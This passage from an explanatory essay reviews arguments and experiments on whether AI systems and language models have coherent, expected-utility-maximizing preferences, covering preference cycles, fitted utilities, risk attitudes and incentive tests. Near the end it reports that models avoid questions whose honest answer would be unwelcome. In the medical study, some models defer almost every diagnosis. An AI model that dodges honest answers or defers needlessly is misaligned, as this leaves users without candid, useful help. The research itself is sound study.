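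Bales judges that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits, so he rejects AVOIDANCE. He thinks weaker claims may still hold. AGI might approximately maximize expected utility, or do so mainly in the situations it is most likely to meet. It might do so where exploitation is a serious risk, which could include most of its dealings with people. Or the risk of exploitation might only bring AGI somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility than it would otherwise be.

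### Three ways optimization can leave inconsistency behind

Dai identified three ways in which strong optimization might still fail to produce a coherent agent.

No training process can test a system in every situation, so a system may behave consistently in familiar situations and inconsistently in new ones. Dai adds that training on a wide enough range of situations might produce an agent that explicitly maximizes expected utility and continues to do so outside those situations. Its utilities for unfamiliar outcomes could then be very hard to predict.

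Developers might also optimize a system to use little computing power, as Eric Drexler has suggested for safety reasons. Such a system might tolerate an inconsistency when removing it would take too much computation. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and a developer who ignored an artificial limit on computing power could gain a large advantage over those who respected it.

Finally, the people doing the optimizing may want an incoherent agent. Peter Eckersley proposed that a system handle moral uncertainty by giving each decision to a randomly chosen part of itself, where each part represents a different moral theory. The system as a whole might then have no consistent preferences. Dai warns that one part could use its turn to make the whole system follow its own theory, or several parts could agree to merge. The DReST agents are a working example of agents with deliberate gaps in their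 preferences, but they don't show whether such gaps would last in a system able to modify itself.

### A pressure toward goal-directed behavior

Grace thinks the triviality objection overlooks what happens inside an agent. Whatever utilities an observer invents for a creature that twitches on the ground, the creature has a reason to stop if it wants something else and can notice the conflict and change. Similarly, two parked cars can look identical from outside, but if the couple in one is happy sitting there and the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, the second car is more likely to drive off.

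In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program wants its user to have both a good gym membership and money, but it weighs these desires inconsistently from one comparison to the next, so it gives money away for nothing. No single purchase proves that it made a mistake, but its own preferences give it a reason to change. Its makers and users also have a reason to change it, and competitors may replace it if it stays the same.

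Grace guesses that this pressure makes goal-directed behavior more likely, and so makes AI at least slightly riskier, but she doesn't know how strong it is. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still aren't coherent and still make the Allais choices. Computers may change faster, since they have already done things that took people far longer. The pressure also doesn't act on a system that has habits but nothing resembling preferences, because such a system has no inner conflict to resolve, although its makers might still correct it.

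This claim is more defensible than AVOIDANCE and close to Bales's weakest conclusion. Its weak point is the step from coherence to goal-directedness, because reform could turn the gym assistant into either a determined seller of memberships or a program that makes small, consistent trade-offs and otherwise follows instructions.

### The conjecture that intelligence reduces coherence

More intelligence might even make an agent less coherent. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. One possible reason is that a more intelligent agent notices more distinctions and has preferences about more things, which gives it more chances to be inconsistent. Three options contain only one set of three that could form a preference cycle, while 100 options contain 161,700.

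The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the *hot mess theory of intelligence*, which holds that behavior tends to become less coherent as intelligence increases. To test it, he asked scientists he knew to list machine learning models, nonhuman organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five raters then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The criteria for coherence included how well an entity's behavior could be explained as optimizing a single fixed utility function. None of the raters knew the hypothesis.

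The raters judged the more intelligent organisms, organizations and machine learning models to be less coherent. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been answering the same question. Sohl-Dickstein called the study a pilot and suggested that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone and only seem less so because people understand fewer of its aims. He also pointed out that a less coherent agent can still be more effective. If an agent's capabilities double while the share it applies coherently falls by a quarter, it achieves 1.5 times as much.

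Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used measurements instead of opinions in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote. They divided a model's error into *bias*, its tendency to make the same mistake every time, and *variance*, its tendency to give different answers to the same question. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always outputs 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 half the time has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

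The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the attempts at each question by length, the longer half was more incoherent, although about equally accurate. The increase in incoherence was therefore not only due to hard questions taking longer.

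The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy general knowledge questions. Their errors tended to be less coherent on the hardest questions, but that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a simple optimization program step by step. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably.

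The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. It also argues that the paper's measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model that is almost never wrong gets an incoherence score near 1 if its few errors are random, while a rock gets a perfect 0. One of the researchers replied, agreeing that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence.

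The measure is also a poor test of expected utility maximization, because a maximin courier that waits every evening is perfectly consistent without maximizing expected utility. The paper's results are more relevant to whether long tasks fail through scattered mistakes or steady pursuit of the wrong goal. Even there, averaging can reduce errors, though this is harder for an agent whose actions can't be undone. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to the same question over several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

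Tests of transitivity bear more directly on the axioms, and they mostly count against Sohl-Dickstein's conjecture. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measures coherence by how likely a model's preferences are to form a cycle. Across 20 models, the more capable ones had stronger and more transitive preferences. Part of the trend comes from weaker models that tend to pick whichever option appears in a certain position. Without the models most biased by position, the correlation between capability and cycles was still −0.60 for comparisons based on the question-and-answer site Quora, but only −0.25 for those based on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The GDPval correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

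The paper argues for using the results that include every model, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for describing behavior. But if capable models have fewer cycles mainly because they no longer tend to pick the first option, the trend is weaker evidence that their goals are becoming more coherent.

Models may also have little room left to improve on tests of transitivity. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B to a perfect 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. The position of the options still influenced models' choices when the options were nearly identical.

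Results are more mixed on a harder test. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies the details of a situation step by step and checks for *strict monotonicity*, meaning that a model's preference keeps moving in the same direction. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

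Reasoning helped at every model size, but the largest model was less consistent than Mini. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning goes with more incoherent errors, because they compared long and short attempts under the same settings. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more coherent in every model except Sonnet 4.

*Incoherent Values?* suggests that distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger model's outputs, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one. If so, size is a poor measure of the optimization that Yudkowsky's argument is about, and a larger model with less consistent preferences isn't necessarily a counterexample to his argument.

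## What choice experiments on language models show

Researchers often ask language models to choose between outcomes, and some conclude from the answers that models have utilities or values. That conclusion can mean that a model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes, that its choices among lotteries fit expected utility, or that the utilities researchers fit to its answers guide what it does elsewhere. Each of these can hold without the next. A courier that follows maximin has a consistent ranking of A, B and C, but its choices among lotteries don't fit expected utility. A chatbot could answer every question about deliveries as an expected utility maximizer would and still work no harder to get a parcel delivered.

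### Fitting a ranking to paired choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues developed a method that several later studies reuse. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them two at a time to 18 open and 5 proprietary models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each one. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select the most informative pairs to ask about.

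They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². In each comparison, the language model picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that it picks x over y is

Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the square root is 1 for every pair. If a model picks A over B 84 percent of the time, A's mean is one unit above B's. If it picks B over C 98 percent of the time, B's is about two units above C's. The fit then predicts that the model will almost always pick A over C, and researchers can check such predictions against choices they left out of the fit.

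The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Preference cycles were also rarer in larger models, occurring in less than 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activations, more accurately in larger models. This indicates that the activations contain information about the utilities, but it doesn't show that the models use that information to choose.

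Later studies found similarly orderly answers. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models from two unnamed companies. They asked each model to choose between every pair from a list of 72 possible donation recipients, and separately to rank 36 of them in a single answer. The ranking derived from the pairwise choices correlated with the direct ranking at 0.91 to 0.92 in every model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, and the fits predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average.

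### What averaging can hide

Language models often favor an option because of where it appears. Mazeika and colleagues deal with this by combining the answers from both orders, so a model that always answers "A" looks exactly indifferent between every pair. Averaging can also produce a ranking that the model never followed. Suppose a model compares X, Y and Z in one order and then in the reverse order:

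| Presentation | Picks X over Y | Picks Y over Z | Picks X over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reverse order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The majority choices form a cycle in each of the first two rows, and the two cycles run in opposite directions. The average still ranks X over Y over Z.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found this in practice. They showed GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 pairs of short scenes and asked which was the worse violation. Each scene violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or sanctity. The scenes came in six levels of severity, and the researchers presented each level in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. For each choice, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible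 answers, without letting it reason first.

| Standard | Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | At least half of the choices on every pair follow one ranking | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | At least nine in ten of the choices on every pair follow one ranking | 8 of 60 |
| Random utility | The choices could come from drawing rankings at random from a fixed mixture | 13 of 60 |

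No model met any of these standards in all 12 of its sets. GPT-5.2 came closest, meeting the weak standard in 10 sets and the high-certainty standard in 6. DeepSeek met the weak standard in 9 sets but the high-certainty standard in none. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or whether a ranking existed, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, the violation that had ranked worst became the second mildest.

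When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had clear rankings, and these were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets.

Some of this variation may be reasonable, because the scenes change from one level of severity to the next, but the order of presentation gives a model no reason to choose differently. The test was also demanding, since choices between scenes of similar severity are likely to be close, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also found an effect of position in close choices. A model could therefore rank very different outcomes consistently without doing so for similar ones.

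### Exchange rates and discount rates

The fitted utilities can also suggest more extreme preferences than the choices themselves. In the best-known result from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They described each outcome as a number N of some good, such as lives saved in one country, and fitted the curve a × ln(N) + b for each good. If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), where b₁ and b₂ are their values of b.

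A shallow slope therefore turns a mild preference into a large exchange rate. If a is 0.1 and the difference in b is 0.23, the exchange rate is about ten to one. But with the spreads used earlier, the model would pick the favored country only 59 percent of the time when the numbers of lives were equal. The ratio would be large mostly because the model hardly responds to the number of lives. One would need to know the slope before treating an exchange rate as a strong national preference.

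The same researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a *hyperbolic* discount curve, in which the value of a payment falls quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, if a payment n months away is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.1n, then $1,000 now beats $1,150 in two months, which is worth $958. If both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth $455 and $479, so the larger one wins. An agent that applied this curve afresh every month would plan to wait for the larger payment, then switch to the smaller one when it became available. This conflicts with Tarsney's assumption of fixed utilities. Every choice in the experiment included $1,000 now, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o would make this switch.

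### Testing the expected utility property

A Thurstonian fit infers the gaps between utilities from how consistently a model chooses one option over another, not from how it treats risk. In the earlier example, B is two-thirds of the way from C to A. If the fitted numbers are also von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the model should be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C. The fitting procedure does not guarantee this indifference.

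Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models value lotteries at their expected utility. They included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, among the options the models chose between. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were a single outcome, then compared this utility with the lottery's expected utility. The average difference between the two was smaller in larger models. The same was true of uncertain events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, for which the model had to judge the chances of individual candidates. For those events, the correlation between the average difference and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.68.

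A model can have a small average error and still violate independence. For example, it might weigh middling probabilities accurately but give extra weight to certainty. It would then do well on even gambles but make the Allais choices.

In another test, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. For example, one starting state might lead to the good end state 70 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Larger models came closer to valuing each starting state by where it was likely to lead, as an agent with instrumental goals would. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that it reflected what the models had learned about how the states were connected.

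*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether several families of models satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms in a consistently larger share of their decisions. However, some of the questions gave the model a clear goal, and satisfying the axioms on those questions shows that a model can calculate, not that it has coherent preferences of its own.

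Failures are also hard to attribute to a particular axiom. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the Allais choices may violate completeness instead of independence, as Isaac Levi argued. Suppose a model has two utility functions. Both assign 0 to winning nothing and 1 to winning $5 million, but one assigns 0.95 to winning $1 million and the other assigns 0.85. The first favors the million in both of Allais's choices, and the second favors the gamble on $5 million in both. Under Levi's rule, the model may take the certain million in one choice and the gamble in the other. A model that makes the Allais choices could therefore have incomplete preferences and no special preference for certainty.

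### Measuring attitudes to risk

Tak and colleagues examined one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely by having it choose between a guaranteed sum and a chance at a larger one. The model switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's expected payoff exceeded the guaranteed sum, so it was close to maximizing expected money. This is a special case of expected utility maximization in which every dollar adds the same utility. The model also showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

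But Qwen3-4B strongly preferred an even chance of winning to a gamble with unknown odds. One such choice is compatible with maximizing expected utility, because the model might assign the unknown gamble less than a 50 percent chance of winning. If it still avoided the unknown gamble after the winning and losing results were swapped, the two choices together would not be compatible, because two opposite results can't both have less than a 50 percent chance.

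When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to simulate fear, the model stopped gambling and acted as if even high probabilities deserved little weight, which resembles Buchak's risk-weighted rule. The utility curve that the researchers fitted for money also became concave, as it would for a cautious expected utility maximizer.

Choices about gambles with a single prize can't distinguish diminishing utility of money from risk weighting. Consider an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the square root of money, and a risk-weighted agent that values every dollar equally and uses r(p) = p². For a probability p of winning G dollars and otherwise nothing, each would pay up to p² × G. But the two agents value a gamble with two different nonzero prizes differently. For an even chance of $100 or $25, the expected utility maximizer would pay up to $56.25 and the risk-weighted agent up to $43.75.

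*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measured attitudes to risk in twelve models that answered without reasoning, including open models and proprietary ones. Each model chose between two portfolios described by expected return μ and standard deviation σ. The researchers assumed that the value of a portfolio is

μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. In a sample question, one portfolio has an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the other 12 and 20 percent. A model picks the riskier one if its β is below about 1.67. All twelve models were risk averse, to degrees that varied between developers. By further training, the researchers could also give an open model a chosen level of risk aversion.

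This formula is a version of expected utility. The term in brackets is the expected square of the return, so the formula gives the expected value of x − βx², where x is the return. Estimating β this way therefore presupposes the rule, so the estimates can't confirm it. The paper's separate consistency tests don't include von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. They include a different condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which here means that adding a plainly worse portfolio shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. This was one of the tests on which the models did worst. Adding the portfolio often changed how strongly a model preferred one option, though such a change affects which option it ranks first only when the two are close.

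### Choices based on a model's own probabilities

When a prompt states the probabilities, a model may do well just by multiplying them by the payoffs. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, made models estimate the probabilities themselves. They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models a series of nine programming contracts. Completing a contract earned $1, failing cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. The researchers ran 512 series. They chose the tasks so that a model could complete about half of them.

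Someone who valued every dollar equally would accept a contract whenever its chance of success was above 50 percent. If losing a dollar mattered twice as much as gaining one, the cutoff would be two-thirds. Barkan and colleagues estimated the models' utility functions from their decisions and found the decisions consistent with expected utility maximization, given the models' own probabilities. But every model was overconfident, so many of them accepted contracts they should have declined.

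Some models became more careful after failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half of the contracts, although its stated confidence fell much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. But the experiment gives little evidence for expected utility over its rivals, because any rule that accepts contracts above some level of confidence would produce similar decisions. For example, Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² sets the cutoff at about 71 percent, and so does expected utility if a loss matters about 2.4 times as much as a gain.

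*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical diagnosis. The researchers asked each model for probabilities and decisions separately. In each case, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then found the utilities of errors and deferral that best explained the model's choices.

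Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If p is the probability of illness, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it and 4p for ruling it out. The model should rule the illness out when p is below 12.5 percent, diagnose it when p is above 50 percent, and defer in between.

The fitted costs correctly described between 61 and 82 percent of each model's decisions. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models what costs they used, the stated costs described only 24 to 58 percent. The models' choices were therefore a better guide to their preferences than their own accounts. Some of the consistency was easy to achieve, however, because in some settings a model deferred almost every time, which a low enough cost of deferral will always explain.

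### Whether the utilities predict other behavior

Expected utility theory is useful for predicting an agent only if the same utilities apply across situations. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. But the models were still reporting what they prefer, so these questions test whether their answers stay consistent across question formats more than whether those answers guide their actions.

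Slama and colleagues tried tasks that were progressively less like the original question. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to, all five models gave advice that closely followed their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often when the choice involved recipients they liked less. The models did both without being told to act on their preferences. But advising a user where to donate is close to stating a preference between the recipients, so a strong correlation is unsurprising.

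The link was much weaker when preferences had to affect the quality of the models' work. The models answered reading comprehension questions and were told in the prompt that correct answers would earn a donation for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. Slama and colleagues report that the significant differences in favor of preferred recipients were under 1 percentage point. On longer tasks involving web searches and computer security, preferences had no detectable effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a slight effect.

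Zhou and Ackerman tested incentives more directly. Their seven models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. After fitting each model's utilities, they asked it to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three AI judges then compared the two entries without knowing which outcome went with which. The researchers repeated the procedure with other changes to the prompt:

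| Comparison | Share won by the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Call for greater effort against no such call | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering a model an outcome it ranked highly made almost no difference to its performance, even when the outcome was saving 1,000 lives. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models could have done better, because a prompt calling for effort easily beat the same baseline that the high-ranked outcomes failed to improve on.

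The call for effort probably succeeded partly because it added about 66 words to the average incident report, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. The extra length doesn't explain why high-ranked outcomes failed, but it may make 76.8 percent too high as a measure of how much the writing improved.

The models may still have the preferences they reported, despite this result. An expected utility maximizer has no reason to work harder for a prize if it doubts that the prize is real or that more effort would help it win. A model that thought the sponsor was fictional could sincerely rank the outcomes and still ignore them while writing. Harmful outcomes did affect writing quality in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, so the models weren't ignoring the sponsor's plans altogether. But training against harmful requests could have produced that effect whether or not the models believed the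 sponsor was real.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may overwhelm weaker preferences about who benefits, or that these preferences may be shallow associations that affect rankings more than behavior. If training overwhelms the preferences, they could reappear when it is unclear what would be helpful in a task. *Value Leakage* (2026) does find that models' persistence in an agentic task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the donation. So elicited preferences sometimes affect actions, but a good fit to paired choices is not enough to predict when they will.

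Games provide another test. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict the models' choices in the final round of several games. There are no later moves to plan for in that round, so poor planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about the model's own monetary payoff.

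### Wording, forced choices and hypothetical stakes

The wording of a prompt can change the utilities that researchers recover. When Yamin and colleagues included a probability of illness in the prompt, even one the model itself had estimated earlier, the models deferred less and the fitted penalty for deferring rose. In expected utility theory, new information changes beliefs but not utilities, yet here a prompt about beliefs also changed the apparent utilities. When the prompt included the model's own probability, the fit described 85 to 100 percent of decisions. Researchers may therefore learn little about behavior under one prompt from high consistency under another.

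Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming more complete. But forcing a model to answer "A" or "B" hides gaps in its preferences, because it can't answer that the two options are incomparable. Researchers could look for such gaps by slightly improving one option and checking whether that settles the choice, as in the example of the courier torn between speed and security.

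Some models tend not to choose. To get enough valid answers, Slama and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply or told it to begin by agreeing. Without these techniques, one model reached the limit of 100 attempts in 37 percent of the donation-advice data. Its usual response to such questions may be closer to expressing no preference than the fitted ranking implies.

The choices in most of these experiments are also hypothetical, so picking an outcome does not bring it about. *AI Revealed Preferences* partly avoids this problem by making models perform the tasks they choose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work of the same length, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer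 would be unwelcome. If one of two otherwise equally preferred questions had this feature, models would choose the other about 86 percent of the time.

These choices had an immediate consequence, so they are better evidence of a disposition to act than answers about distant events. They show only which tasks a model chooses, not how hard it works on them. The study's 20 models include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of cost. Since preferences were stronger in the more capable of the 20 models, the incentives that failed in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment may work on newer systems.
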